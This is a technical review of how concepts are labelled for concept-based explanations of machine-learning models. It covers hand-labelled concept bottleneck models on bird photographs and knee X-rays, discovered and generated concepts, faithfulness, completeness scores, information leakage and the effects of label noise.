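# How concepts are labelled for concept-based explanations: hand labels, discovered concepts, partial labels and generated concepts compared

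## What a concept annotation is, and what faithfulness and coverage mean

A concept-based explanation accounts for a machine-learning model's output in terms that people use. Suppose a neural network names the species of a bird from a photograph. It takes in pixel values, each layer turns them into a new list of numbers (its activations), and the last layer produces a score for every species. Older explanation methods mark the pixels that most influenced the highest score. If they mark the head, a viewer can't tell whether the network relied on the shape of the beak, its colour or a stripe above the eye. A concept-based explanation would be "parrot, because of the hooked beak".

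Concept annotation means deciding which concepts an explanation can use, such as "hooked beak", and which photographs show them. People can do this by hand, which is expensive, or algorithms and other AI models can do it more cheaply. The choice affects the faithfulness and coverage of the explanations. An explanation is faithful if it describes what the model really does, in terms that mean what they appear to mean. Coverage is how much of the model's behaviour, and of what people want to ask about, the available concepts can describe.

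### Concepts, vocabulary and grounding

Researchers use the word "concept" loosely. *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, counts colours, objects and even ideas as concepts. *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* (Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues, 2024) defines a concept as anything that natural language can describe, such as "fluffy" or "fluffy ear". Both definitions depend on a person being able to recognise the concept, as when a birder looks at a photograph and decides whether the beak is hooked.

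*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026), which presents the language model Steerling-8B, defines a concept as a variable paired with a description. The variable takes part in computing the model's output, and can be a single activation or a direction in the space of activations, for example. The description is for human readers and consists of a short label, a sentence and a few characteristic words. An annotation is needed to link the variable to the description, because nothing in the network's mathematics does so.

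Labelling concepts takes two decisions, which *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) calls "semantics" and "grounding". It reviewed more than 100 papers, which had mostly left the distinction implicit. Semantics fixes the concept vocabulary, the list of concepts that an explanation may use. Grounding links each concept on the list to the inputs or internal activity in which it is present. For example, *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) used a popular collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with a vocabulary of 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. Grounding there means deciding which pictures show a hooked beak, how strongly a beak must curve to qualify, and what to do when a branch hides it, none of which the list settles.

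The two decisions can come in either order. In the top-down order, the list of concepts comes first, and the system then learns to detect them. Knab and colleagues find that this order is used mostly where experts or large pretrained models already have a good idea of what matters. In the bottom-up order, an algorithm first finds recurring patterns in the data or in the network, and a person or another model then names them. A top-down list may include a concept that a model cannot learn from the data or that does not help with the task. A bottom-up search may return a pattern that has no good name.

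### Explaining a finished model and building concepts in

Concept-based methods also differ in whether concepts are introduced after training or built into the model. A post-hoc explanation measures concepts in a model that was trained without regard to them, and these measurements play no part in the model's prediction. A concept bottleneck model that identifies species from photographs first predicts the concepts in a photograph, then uses them to predict the species. Koh and colleagues write this as $f(g(x))$, where $g$ predicts concepts from the input $x$ and $f$ computes the output from those predictions alone. $f$ is usually simple, often a weighted sum, so a user can see how much "hooked beak" contributed to "parrot".

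The bottleneck also lets a person intervene on a concept's value. Suppose a leaf covers half the beak and the model gives "hooked beak" a value of 0.1. A birder who can see the hook replaces 0.1 with 1, and the model recomputes the species. Koh and colleagues stress that this changes a value inside the model and doesn't show what would happen to the bird if its beak were different. They contrast the bottleneck with a network that predicts attributes and species side by side from the same layers. Such a network may predict every attribute correctly, but editing an attribute doesn't change the predicted species, because the network doesn't compute the species from the attributes.

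Post-hoc methods can be applied to models already in use and do not affect their accuracy. But as Poeta and colleagues point out, these methods cannot guarantee that the model uses the concepts, since nothing in its training required it to. A bottleneck guarantees that the model uses its concept variables, but it requires training a new model and sometimes reduces accuracy. It does not guarantee that those variables represent the concepts they are named after.

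### Four annotation strategies

Poeta and colleagues sort methods by how much human annotation of concepts they use. For the bird classifier their four classes look like this:

- Supervised: people draw up the list of attributes and label photographs for every attribute on it.
- Unsupervised: nobody labels concepts. An algorithm groups image parts or activations that resemble each other, and one of the groups may turn out to consist of hooked beaks.
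- Hybrid: people label a few attributes, and the system learns further concept variables without labels.
- Generated (the survey's word is "generative"): a separate AI model supplies the vocabulary or the labels. A language model might list what parrots look like, and a vision-language model, trained on images and text together, then scores how well each phrase fits each photograph. CLIP is the vision-language model that researchers use most often for this.

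In the survey's tables, only the supervised and unsupervised classes include post-hoc methods, and the other two contain only models built around concepts. The survey covers papers up to July 2023 and lists just two systems that use generated concepts. Reliance on CLIP and language models for both vocabulary and grounding has since grown, according to Knab and colleagues.

Papers classify these methods differently. *CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for concept bottleneck models, uses only two classes and counts generated vocabularies as unsupervised because, like other unsupervised methods, they don't need concept labels from people. A result for "unsupervised" models in one paper can therefore concern systems that another paper calls generative.

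Some systems fit more than one class under any scheme. In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) start with a trained image classifier and train a sparse autoencoder on it, a second network that rewrites the classifier's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Each entry is a candidate concept without a name. To name it, they show GPT-4.1, a language model that also accepts images, ten images that strongly activate the entry and ten that do not, and ask for a short description. Half of the second ten closely resemble the first ten, so the description has to capture a subtle difference. GPT-4.1 then labels the concept as present or absent in up to about 1,000 images, shown in five-by-five grids. They train a new bottleneck model on these labels.

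Here an algorithm determines what the concepts are about, which makes the system unsupervised, while a separate AI model provides the names and the labels, which makes it generated. De Santis and colleagues include the labelling step because they regard a name as "only a hypothesis" about what a dictionary entry does, and they do not want to use the entries themselves as the bottleneck based on a guess. However, if an entry responds to any beak in profile and GPT-4.1 calls it "hooked beak", the labels may follow the name, despite the sample images that accompany each request, and the new model may then learn a concept that the old one did not have.

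*Concepts from Representations* (2026) describes a similar pipeline built on CLIP that adds a filter. After one model has summarised each discovered concept from its strongest images, a language model scores the concepts, and only those with high scores are kept. Its instructions reserve high scores for concepts that are visible, help to tell classes apart and are not shortcuts such as descriptions of the background. The language model could therefore remove an entry for open water behind the bird, even though an algorithm had found it in the data. For systems like these, naming a single class of annotation tells a reader little, so it is better to state the sources of the vocabulary and the grounding separately.

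### Two kinds of faithfulness

*FACE* (2025) uses a common definition, under which an explanation is faithful if the concepts it highlights are the ones the model uses for its prediction. To test this, researchers remove the supposedly most important concepts from the network's internal representation, one after another, and measure how fast accuracy drops. A steep drop indicates that the model relied on them. This tests the concept variables but not the words attached to them, because deleting a variable has the same effect whatever its label.

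Madsen and colleagues therefore split the notion in two. Causal faithfulness concerns the variable: the explanation correctly predicts how the output changes when someone changes the variable. They set three conditions for it. The variable must be part of the computation that produces the output. The predicted change $\hat{\Delta}\ell$ in the output score must agree with the observed change $\Delta\ell$ within a tolerance $\xi$:

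$$|\Delta\ell - \hat{\Delta}\ell| \le \xi$$

The change must also be one that training prepared the model for. If a value never exceeded 1 in training, setting it to 50 shows only how the model extrapolates.

A bottleneck model whose output is a weighted sum of concept values meets the agreement condition exactly. Suppose "hooked beak" has a value of 0.9 and a weight of 2 in the parrot score. According to the explanation, setting the value to 0 will lower the score by 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, and recomputing the output gives the same drop.

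Semantic faithfulness means that the name given to a variable correctly states what the variable encodes. The arithmetic in the parrot example would be the same if the variable were named "webbed feet". Madsen and colleagues give a subtler case, in which a variable labelled "sports" also encodes gender. The explanation correctly predicts how the output changes when an engineer turns the variable down, so it is causally faithful. But the name is incomplete, and an engineer who thinks they are adjusting only sports also changes how the model treats gender.

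The opposite failure is typical of post-hoc methods. A probe, which is a simple classifier trained on a network's activations, may detect hooked beaks without error, so the name "hooked beak" is accurate. But the network may not use that information when it predicts the species, and then an explanation that cites the beak is wrong about the cause of the prediction.

Checking a concept's name is harder than checking its effect. The usual measure is concept accuracy, the share of held-out photographs on which the predicted concept matches the label. If nearly all hook-beaked birds in the collection are also green, a detector of green plumage will score well on "hooked beak". Alshami and colleagues use two tests that such a detector is less likely to pass. The first measures what share of the pixels' influence on the concept prediction comes from the region where the concept is, such as the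 beak. The second uses synthetic images in which one attribute of a bird has been swapped for another, and checks whether the model detects the new attribute and stops detecting the old one. Testing five supervised bottleneck models, they found that a model can predict both concepts and species accurately but localise the concepts poorly. Discovered concepts have no labels to compare with, so Alshami and colleagues can only measure whether the image regions that a concept responds to look alike. Similar regions show that there is something to name, but not that a given name fits it.

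### Leakage

The "sports" variable is an example of leakage: a concept variable carries information about the output that its name does not describe. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, gives a formal version. Let $C_i$ be the true label of a concept, $\hat{C}_i$ the model's representation of it and $Y$ the output label, here the species. Mutual information, written $I$, measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. A variable leaks information about the task when

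$$I(\hat{C}_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y),$$

that is, when the model's "hooked beak" value tells more about the species than the fact of having a hooked beak would. It leaks information about another concept, say "green plumage", when the same inequality holds with that concept in place of $Y$.

If 200 species are equally common, identifying one takes $\log_2 200$, or about 7.6 bits. A yes-or-no label that divides the species in half supplies 1 bit. The model's prediction of that label is usually a decimal number. If parrots of one species tend to get 0.91 and those of another 0.97, the difference helps distinguish the species, although a human reader would take both values to mean "yes, hooked". Alshami and colleagues measure leakage by subtracting the label's information from the prediction's and dividing by the total uncertainty about the output. A prediction that supplied 3 bits would score $(3-1)/7.6$,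 or about 0.26.

This measure detects only information beyond what the label supplies. Suppose a variable named "hooked beak" actually tracked green plumage, which divided the species equally well. The variable and the label would each supply 1 bit, so the leakage score would be zero even though the name was completely false. A low score is therefore only weak evidence that a name is right, though a high score is good evidence that it is incomplete.

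Some models include a residual, a path that carries information to the output without passing through any named concept, such as a set of extra, unlabelled variables next to the bottleneck. Designers add one when the vocabulary is too small for the task. Espinosa Zarlenga treats this path as a form of leakage too. However, a model's explanation can include how much of an output came through the residual, whereas nothing marks the part of a leaking concept, such as "hooked beak", that is about something else.

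Most researchers regard leakage as a defect to remove. Espinosa Zarlenga disagrees, because concept sets in practice almost always lack something the task needs. For example, a model without "scales" in its vocabulary will struggle to recognise reptiles. It loses accuracy if its variables carry only the listed concepts, but leakage can prevent that loss. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that interventions can still work if training also penalises wrong outputs when all concepts have their correct values, and calls such leakage benign. The paper adds that no user could fully reconstruct the reasons for an output from an incomplete vocabulary, even without leakage. The argument is persuasive about accuracy and interventions, but it does not help a reader of the explanation, who sees "hooked beak, 0.97" and cannot know that the last digit stands for a species. Benign leakage is still a failure of semantic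 faithfulness, though a designer may have good reason to accept it.

### Coverage and the completeness score

Incomplete vocabularies are a problem of coverage, which also has two sides. Predictive coverage is the share of a model's behaviour that the concepts account for. Madsen and colleagues express it for a single output score as a sum,

$$\ell = \sum_c \phi_c + \rho,$$

where $\phi_c$ is the contribution of concept $c$ and $\rho$ is the residual, and they require the concepts to account for at least a stated fraction. They file this requirement under semantic faithfulness. The two can part company, however: a model may have ten impeccably named concepts that explain a tenth of what it does.

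Vocabulary coverage is whether the set includes the concepts a person needs to ask about. A list of bird attributes has no entry for the water behind a duck, so nobody can use it to ask whether the classifier recognises ducks by the water. Poeta and colleagues describe the same gap in Network Dissection, a post-hoc method that matches the units of a network with concepts from a labelled image collection. The method will not detect that a unit responds to a concept missing from the collection, even if people would readily understand that concept.

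A set of concepts can have high predictive coverage without high vocabulary coverage. For example, a bird's attributes may be enough to compute its species but not to answer the question about the water. Lee and colleagues note that unsupervised methods for discovering concepts, by contrast, achieve completeness by design but risk finding patterns that no one can interpret, and that someone must still label what the algorithm finds.

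The standard measure of predictive coverage is the completeness score, which Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, introduced for finished networks. They keep only the concept scores of an input, train a small network to translate those scores back into activations, feed the result through the remaining layers of the original model and count correct answers. Then

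$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\text{accuracy from concepts} - \text{chance}}{\text{accuracy of the full model} - \text{chance}}.$$

Suppose the bird classifier is right on 80% of photographs, and predictions from the concept scores alone are right on 60%. With 200 equally common species, guessing is right 0.5% of the time, so the score is $(60 - 0.5)/(80 - 0.5)$, or about 0.75, which is almost the same as without the correction for chance. With only two equally common species, guessing would be right 50% of the time, and the same accuracies would give a score of $(60 - 50)/(80 - 50)$, or about 0.33.

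The definition of completeness uses the best possible translation from concept scores to activations, but in practice the researcher trains one particular network (Yeh and colleagues used two layers with 500 hidden units). A weaker network would make the same concepts look less complete. The score also compares two accuracies and does not measure how often the concepts and the full model agree. In the example, both could be right on 60% of the photographs or on as few as 40%, and completeness would be 0.75 either way.

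Completeness also does not divide neatly among concepts. Yeh and colleagues construct a model whose output depends on whether an odd or even number of independent concepts is present. The completeness score is 1 with all the concepts but falls to 0 if any one is removed, because the rest predict the output no better than guessing.

Most importantly, a high completeness score does not mean that the concepts' names are right, because the formula does not use them. Swapping the labels "hooked beak" and "webbed feet" would leave every term unchanged. Eight yes-or-no variables have 256 combinations, enough to give each of 200 species its own code. A model with eight such variables could therefore reach a completeness of 1 even if their labels described eight parts of the bird unrelated to the code. Yeh and colleagues observe that a very high score for concepts that make no sense to people may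 mean that the network relies on something hard to explain.

A concept bottleneck can classify images accurately even when its concepts are irrelevant to the task. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) built bottlenecks for ImageNet100, a task with 100 classes of photographs, and replaced sensible concepts with random strings of letters or vocabulary from Roman law. Accuracy stayed above 85%. This happens because many recent bottlenecks compute concept values as a linear function of the image representation, and the output as a linear function of the concept values. Two linear steps in a row amount to one, so with enough concepts the second step can undo the first, and the model becomes an ordinary linear classifier whose intermediate values have concept names. Tapli and colleagues add a nonlinear step to the computation of the concept values, so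 that an irrelevant vocabulary lowers accuracy. This change exposes a list that is bad as a whole, but checking whether the variable called "hooked beak" responds to hooked beaks still requires testing it on photographs of birds.

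## Birds and knees: every concept labelled by people

In supervised annotation, people both choose the concepts and decide which examples show them, so one would expect the names to be right. Koh and colleagues tried this in 2020 on photographs of birds and X-rays of knees. Researchers had built bottlenecks with concepts chosen by people for faces and animals in 2009, but neural networks that went straight from pixels to output soon became more accurate. Koh and colleagues showed that a modern network could have a concept layer in the middle and lose little accuracy. Their version of the bird labels has since become the standard test for bottleneck models, so it is the best place to check whether hand labels ensure that a concept means what its name says.

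### The two sets of labels

The bird photographs come from Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB), which originally listed 312 yes-or-no attributes. For each photograph, one crowdworker who was not a bird expert marked the attributes and rated their certainty in each answer from 1 to 4. Many attributes are similar, and workers applied them differently. For the same species, some marked the belly as red and others as rufous, a reddish brown.

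Koh and colleagues turned these marks into concept labels by majority vote. For each species and attribute, they counted the photographs in which workers had marked the attribute. If workers had marked black wings in more than half of the crow photographs, every crow was labelled as having black wings, and otherwise none was. They then kept only the 112 attributes that at least 10 species had after the vote.

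The 36,369 X-rays come from 4,172 patients in the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a study of people who had knee osteoarthritis or were at risk of it. The model predicts a severity grade, which Koh and colleagues put on a scale from 0 to 3. Its ten concepts are grades for features such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space at particular places in the knee. Radiologists use these features to decide the severity grade, so the concepts suit the task unusually well. Each X-ray has its own concept labels, so two knees with the same severity grade can have different labels.

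Even so, people did not supply all of the knee labels. Radiologists graded most of the concepts only in participants who had reached a certain severity in at least one knee. For everyone else, Koh and colleagues followed earlier work and entered zero, assuming the features were absent. They also removed 8 of the original 18 concepts, including cysts and a form of calcification, because at least 95% of the training X-rays lacked them and the model could not learn them well. This reduces vocabulary coverage, so a doctor who suspects a cyst can't get a prediction about it from the model.

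### Three ways to train a bottleneck

Training adjusts the concept predictor $g$ and the output predictor $f$ to reduce a loss, a number that grows as predictions get worse. For a yes-or-no concept with label $c$ and predicted probability $\hat{c}$, the concept loss is

$$L_C = -\left[c \log \hat{c} + (1-c)\log(1-\hat{c})\right].$$

If the label is "hooked beak", the loss is about 0.11 when the model gives it a probability of 0.9 and about 2.30 when the model gives it 0.1. The task loss $L_Y$ similarly measures the error in the predicted species. For the knee data, both losses are squared differences because the gradings are numbers.

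Koh and colleagues compared three training schemes:

- Independent: $g$ learns to predict the concept labels from images, and $f$ learns to predict the output from the concept labels. Only when the model is in use does $f$ receive the predictions of $g$.
- Sequential: $g$ learns in the same way, and $f$ then learns from the predictions of $g$.
- Joint: both parts learn at once, by minimising the sum $L_Y + \lambda \sum_j L_{C_j}$ over the training examples, where $j$ runs over the concepts and $\lambda$ sets how much the concept labels count.

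Joint training approaches the sequential scheme as $\lambda$ becomes very large. If $\lambda$ is zero, training does not use the concept labels and produces an ordinary network with a narrow layer. Koh and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 1 for the knee data and 0.01 for the bird data.

The training method affects what a concept value can come to mean. Under independent training, $f$ learns from zeros and ones, so it can't pick up information about the species from $g$'s decimal outputs, whereas under sequential training it can. Under joint training, errors in predicting the species also change $g$, which can turn "hooked beak" into whatever best separates the species.

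### Accuracy and corrections

On the knees, the bottlenecks were about as accurate as an ordinary network or slightly better. On the birds they were worse, though joint training closed most of the gap:

| Training | Knee grade: root mean square error | Species wrong | Bird concepts wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
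| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% | – |

A sequential bottleneck also needed only about a quarter of the X-rays to match an ordinary network trained on all of them. Concept errors on birds were low, and below the 9% error of a linear probe on the ordinary network. But for the average concept, "no" labels outnumber "yes" labels by about nine to one, so a model that always answered "no" would be right most of the time. The F1 score, which gives no credit for a correct "no", was still high, at 0.92 out of 1.

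To test interventions, Koh and colleagues simulated an expert by replacing the model's concept predictions with the data set's labels. Correcting two knee concepts reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. On the birds, they corrected related attributes together, since a person who can see the wing can label every wing colour at once, and they had to correct several such groups to get a large gain. The order of correction also matters: in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023) halved the species error by correcting 11 of the 28 groups at random, or 7 if they began with the most uncertain predictions.

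Independent bottlenecks gained most from corrections because their $f$ had learned from true concept labels, which are what corrections supply. But when Koh and colleagues trained a joint knee model with $\lambda$ at only 0.01, supplying the true concept values made its grades slightly worse. Its $f$ had evidently learned to treat the concept values as something other than the named concepts.

Another experiment also favours hand labels. Koh and colleagues pasted the birds onto new backgrounds so that each species always appeared in one kind of place during training, then shuffled the places for the test. The ordinary network got the species wrong 62.7% of the time, and the bottlenecks between 48% and 50%. Several species share each concept, so a background predicts a concept less well than it predicts a species, and using the background therefore helped the bottlenecks less in training.

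### What the majority vote does to the labels

The vote corrects many of the crowdworkers' mistakes, but it also replaces some correct marks with false ones, because it gives every photograph of a species the same 112 labels. Males and females of one species can differ in plumage, as can adults and young birds, and a photograph may show only the head. Koh and colleagues knew of these exceptions and considered the approximation mostly true.

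Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, compared the voted labels with the original marks. The two agree on about 82% of pairs of photograph and concept, and on 84% of those where the worker was fully certain. In almost two thirds of the conflicts, the worker marked an attribute as present that the species label lists as absent. Either the worker or the voted label may be wrong in a conflict, so 18% is not the error rate of the voted labels. The disagreement does affect how to interpret the 97% concept accuracy, because a model that reproduced every worker's marks exactly would score only 82% against the voted labels. Saralajew and colleagues infer that a much higher score requires predicting what is typical of the species, whether or not it is visible. This goes a little too far, since a good model could also notice things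 that a careless worker missed. It certainly holds for hidden parts, though. If a photograph shows only a bird's head, the model has to predict the leg colour from what is typical of the species.

The vote also gives every bird of a species the same 112 labels, and those labels nearly always identify the species. When Park, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, replaced every predicted concept of a bird model with its voted label, the model's accuracy at identifying species was 99.8%. Saralajew and colleagues gave classifiers the workers' original marks for the same 112 attributes, and the best reached 37.5%. *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models* (2023) accordingly lists the bird concepts as a complete set with the vote and as an incomplete set without it. More careful labelling of individual photographs would probably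 raise the 37.5%, because the workers' errors lower it. Still, a good part of the labels' apparent ability to predict species comes from the vote rather than from what the photographs show.

Shin and colleagues give the example of black terns, most of which have black underparts in the collection, though some have white. A model trained on voted labels may name the wrong species if it correctly predicts white underparts for one of these birds, but it gets the species right if it wrongly predicts black. To help the model, a birder would have to enter black for a bird with white underparts.

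Shin and colleagues found a related problem with parts that are out of sight. When researchers simulate corrections, they commonly set the concepts of a hidden part to zero, as Koh and colleagues did. Shin and colleagues did this with photographs for which the model had already predicted every concept correctly. The corrections should have changed nothing, but the species error rose to more than seven times its original level. A zero for "black wing" means that the wing is not black, but the colour of a hidden wing is unknown.

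### Leakage under full supervision

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, tested whether the bottleneck restricts what reaches the output. They jointly trained knee models with one concept each and compared them with an "oracle", a model that predicts the severity grade from the true value of that concept. A variable that held only its concept should do about as well as the oracle. Depending on the concept, the oracle's error was between 0.59 and 0.80. The one-concept joint models had errors between 0.44 and 0.50, only slightly worse than the 0.42 of a joint model with all ten concepts. A variable named after a bone spur in one place therefore carried most of the information the network had about the whole knee.

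Independent models had errors of 0.58 to 0.79 and sequential models had errors of 0.56 to 0.76, both close to the oracle's. Margeloiu and colleagues concluded that independent training may be the only scheme that achieves the intended benefits of bottlenecks. With all ten true gradings, the oracle's error fell to 0.16. The knee concepts are therefore enough to predict the severity grade well, and most of the bottlenecks' remaining error comes from misreading the X-ray.

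Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that sequential training can leak as well. They removed every 4 and 5 from a set of handwritten digits and used "is a 4" and "is a 5" as the only concepts. Both labels are "no" for every remaining image, so they can't help a model tell whether a digit is odd or even, and a model that relied on them alone would be right 50% of the time. The sequential bottleneck was right 69% of the time. Its concept values were probabilities, so a digit shaped rather like a 4 got a slightly higher "is a 4" value than other digits, and the second part of the model had learned to use these small differences.

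Leakage can improve accuracy more when the vocabulary is short. The output depends on the input only through the concept values, so if those values contain only the information in the labels, the model cannot be more accurate than the best possible guess from the labels. Mahinpei and colleagues constructed a case where this limit is easy to calculate. Each example has three independent numbers, and the task is to say whether at least two are positive. The vocabulary covers the signs of only two of them. When those two signs agree, which happens half the time, they determine the answer. When they differ, the answer depends on the missing number, and a guess is right half the time. The best accuracy from the two labels is therefore 75%.

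The jointly trained bottleneck did far better than the labels allow. Its AUC, a measure of ranking where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.999, compared with 0.875 for a network given the two true signs. The information about the third number had to pass through the two named variables, and each of them predicted that number's sign with an AUC of about 0.75. Adding a spare, unlabelled variable did not reliably move this information out of the named ones.

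A designer with a short list of concepts can accept lower accuracy, tolerate leakage or lengthen the list. Labelling one more attribute by hand in the bird dataset requires 11,788 more judgements. Espinosa Zarlenga's defence of benign leakage applies here. Saralajew and colleagues also accept that some leakage may be needed when concepts are missing, but they ask researchers to find out where the extra accuracy comes from before crediting it to the concepts.

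### Two proposed cures

One way to reduce leakage is to round the concept values to zero or one. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) calls a bottleneck "hard" if $f$ receives only zeros and ones, and "soft" if it receives probabilities. It defines leakage as the information that the soft values $\hat{c}$ add about the output $y$ once the hard values $c$ are known, or $I(y;\hat{c}\,|\,c)$. By this definition, a hard bottleneck cannot leak. Rounding works in simple cases. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) used artificial data in which the concepts had no bearing on the output. A soft bottleneck still reached high accuracy, but rounding reduced it to about 0.5, as expected with irrelevant concepts.

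On the birds, rounding has almost no effect. Saralajew and colleagues trained a simple classifier to name the species from the concept values of a joint bottleneck. It was right 69.0% of the time with the decimals and 68.5% without them. After the vote, the pattern of "yes" and "no" already identifies the species, so the decimals add little. With a bottleneck trained on the workers' original marks, rounding lowered accuracy more, from 57.2% to 52.1%, still well above the 37.5% achievable from the marks themselves. Mahinpei and colleagues had warned that even hard concepts with no meaning can together encode a good deal about an image.

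Independent training, the other remedy, stops $f$ from learning to use the decimals. But $g$ still learns from labels that depend on the species, so any clue to the species helps it predict every concept. Saralajew and colleagues measured this by training concept predictors without any species loss, limiting how much of the image each concept value could depend on, and then fitting a classifier to the values. With an ordinary network, whose values can depend on most of the image, the classifier identified 72% of species. This fell to 43% when each value could depend only on a patch 33 pixels wide, 32% with 17 pixels and 16% with 9 pixels.

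Most of the species information in the ordinary network's concept values therefore came from beyond a small patch, although nobody had trained those values to predict species. Some of the decline in species accuracy occurred because a tiny patch is too small to show a shape or a pattern, and concept accuracy also fell, from 95.8% to 76.2%. Joint training made the problem worse, raising the 33-pixel model's species accuracy from 43% to 55% while lowering its concept accuracy from 90.4% to 70.6%.

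### Concepts predicted from the wrong part of the bird

A variable that means "wing pattern" should depend on the wing. Margeloiu and colleagues mapped the pixels that most influenced each concept value. The maps for "wing pattern" covered the entire bird, and those for "leg colour" missed the leg, under both independent and joint training. In *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023), Furby, Cunnington and colleagues found that the influential pixels were often at the bird's eye, and that a model could predict an attribute of a part when the part wasn't visible. Such maps are only suggestive, and Margeloiu and colleagues suspected that existing methods of making them were poorly suited to bottlenecks.

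Huang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models*, measured how often a model's concept predictions relied on the right part of the bird. CUB records the positions of 15 body parts. For each concept that belongs to a part, they found the point in the photograph that most influenced the prediction, drew a box of 90 by 90 pixels around it and checked whether the part was inside. In Koh and colleagues' model, the part was inside in only 11.7% to 26.2% of cases, depending on which of eight networks processed the images. Removing parts of the picture gives more direct evidence. When Huang and colleagues erased the bird's head from one photograph, the model's probability for a grey forehead fell only from 86.4% to 82.7%.

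They also built a better model, which compares small regions of the image with learned templates of bird parts and predicts the concepts from the matches. Extra loss terms keep positions in the network aligned with positions in the photograph. The model scored between 42.4% and 70.5% at similar or better species accuracy, without using the recorded part positions in training. So a bottleneck can rely on the wrong parts less often and still be accurate, although even this model fails in a large share of cases.

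*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2024) formally defines the requirement. A concept's local region is the smallest set of input features that fully determines it, and changes outside this region should not affect the concept's value. Raman and colleagues distinguish breaches of this requirement from leakage, because a variable can depend on irrelevant pixels even if those pixels contain no information about the output. One of their tests masks either the relevant part of the image or an unrelated part. Saralajew and colleagues report that neither mask changed concept accuracy on the birds by more than 3.5 points in the two bottleneck variants that Raman and colleagues tested.

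The labels are partly responsible. Saralajew and colleagues trained one 33-pixel model on the voted labels and another on the workers' original marks, then checked how often the patch behind a concept value was near the right body part. With the voted labels, it was near the right part for 80% of head concepts but only 18% of body concepts. With the original marks, the figures were 59% and 46%. A bird's head identifies its species, and after the vote, anything that identifies the species also predicts the labels for the wing, belly and tail. Labels for individual photographs weaken this shortcut, but they did not help with small parts (8% for tails and 4% for legs). They also reduce species accuracy, which fell from 72.6% to 58.2% in a joint bottleneck.

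Users may not notice the problem in a popular variant, the concept embedding model, which represents each concept by a list of numbers but displays only a single probability for it. When Saralajew and colleagues blurred the body part that a concept refers to, the displayed probability fell by only 0.034 on average, yet the predicted species changed in 19.4% of cases. The species prediction depends on numbers the user does not see. A classifier that received only the displayed values named 69.7% of species correctly, compared with 76.9% for the full model.

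### Random mistakes and their remedies

A bottleneck can fail badly if crowdworkers' errors aren't corrected. Park and colleagues treated the voted bird labels as clean and flipped each one with a fixed probability before training. Species accuracy fell from 74.3% to 50.4% with a fifth of the labels flipped, and to 4.0% with two fifths flipped. On a dataset of 50 kinds of animals, the same levels of flipping reduced accuracy from 86.5% to 82.3% and then to 41.9%. Flipping the species labels did much less damage than flipping the concept labels.

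The collapse hardly shows in concept accuracy, which was still 85.4% on the birds at the highest noise level, when species accuracy was 4.0%. Accuracy fell to 39.6% on about 23% of the concepts and stayed near 99% on the others. For 189 of the 200 species, the five concepts with the most weight in the prediction all belonged to the group whose accuracy fell. Park and colleagues suspect that such concepts are more ambiguous, and note that noise may obscure rare ones. The arithmetic supports the second explanation. If 100 of 1,000 photographs show a hooked beak and a fifth of the labels are flipped, 80 correct "yes" labels remain and 180 false ones are added, so fewer than a third of the "yes" labels are right.

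Correcting concepts after training doesn't fully repair the model. With two fifths of the labels flipped, supplying every true concept value raised species accuracy only to 53.1%, because $f$ had learned the wrong weights. Park and colleagues therefore propose one remedy during training and another when the model is used. With a fifth of the labels flipped, sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that favours weights that can change slightly with little increase in the loss, raised accuracy from 50.4% to 54.2%. Asking a person to correct the five most uncertain concepts helped more, raising the accuracy of the model trained without it to 71.2%, compared with 56.2% for five random corrections. With both remedies and ten corrections, accuracy reached 85.1%.

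Penaloza, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization*, change the concept loss instead. They adapt a method that trains language models on comparisons, and assume only that a human label is better than the model's guess, not that it is correct. At each step, the model draws a guess from its predicted probabilities, and training moves the prediction towards the label only if the guess disagrees with it. On average, this multiplies the usual adjustment by the probability the model gives the opposite answer. If the model gives the label a probability of 0.7, the average adjustment shrinks from 0.3 to 0.09.

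They prove that noise distorts these smaller adjustments less. But the adjustment barely shrinks when the model firmly contradicts a label, which is when the label is most likely to be false. If the model gives the label a probability of 0.1, for example, the adjustment only falls from 0.9 to 0.81. Despite this weakness, the new loss raised species accuracy on the birds from 75.3% to 80.0% without added noise. In a more realistic test, Penaloza and colleagues flipped between 10% and 40% of the labels, with more flips where the crowdworker had been less certain. Species accuracy was then 73.3% with the usual loss and 79.3% with the new one.

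The model trained with the usual loss dropped only 2 points in that test, whereas Park and colleagues' model dropped 16.6 points when they flipped 10% of the labels. This may be because Penaloza and colleagues trained both parts jointly and left the species labels intact, so the species labels could still shape the concept values when the concept labels were wrong. If so, some of this robustness comes from species information leaking into the concept values.

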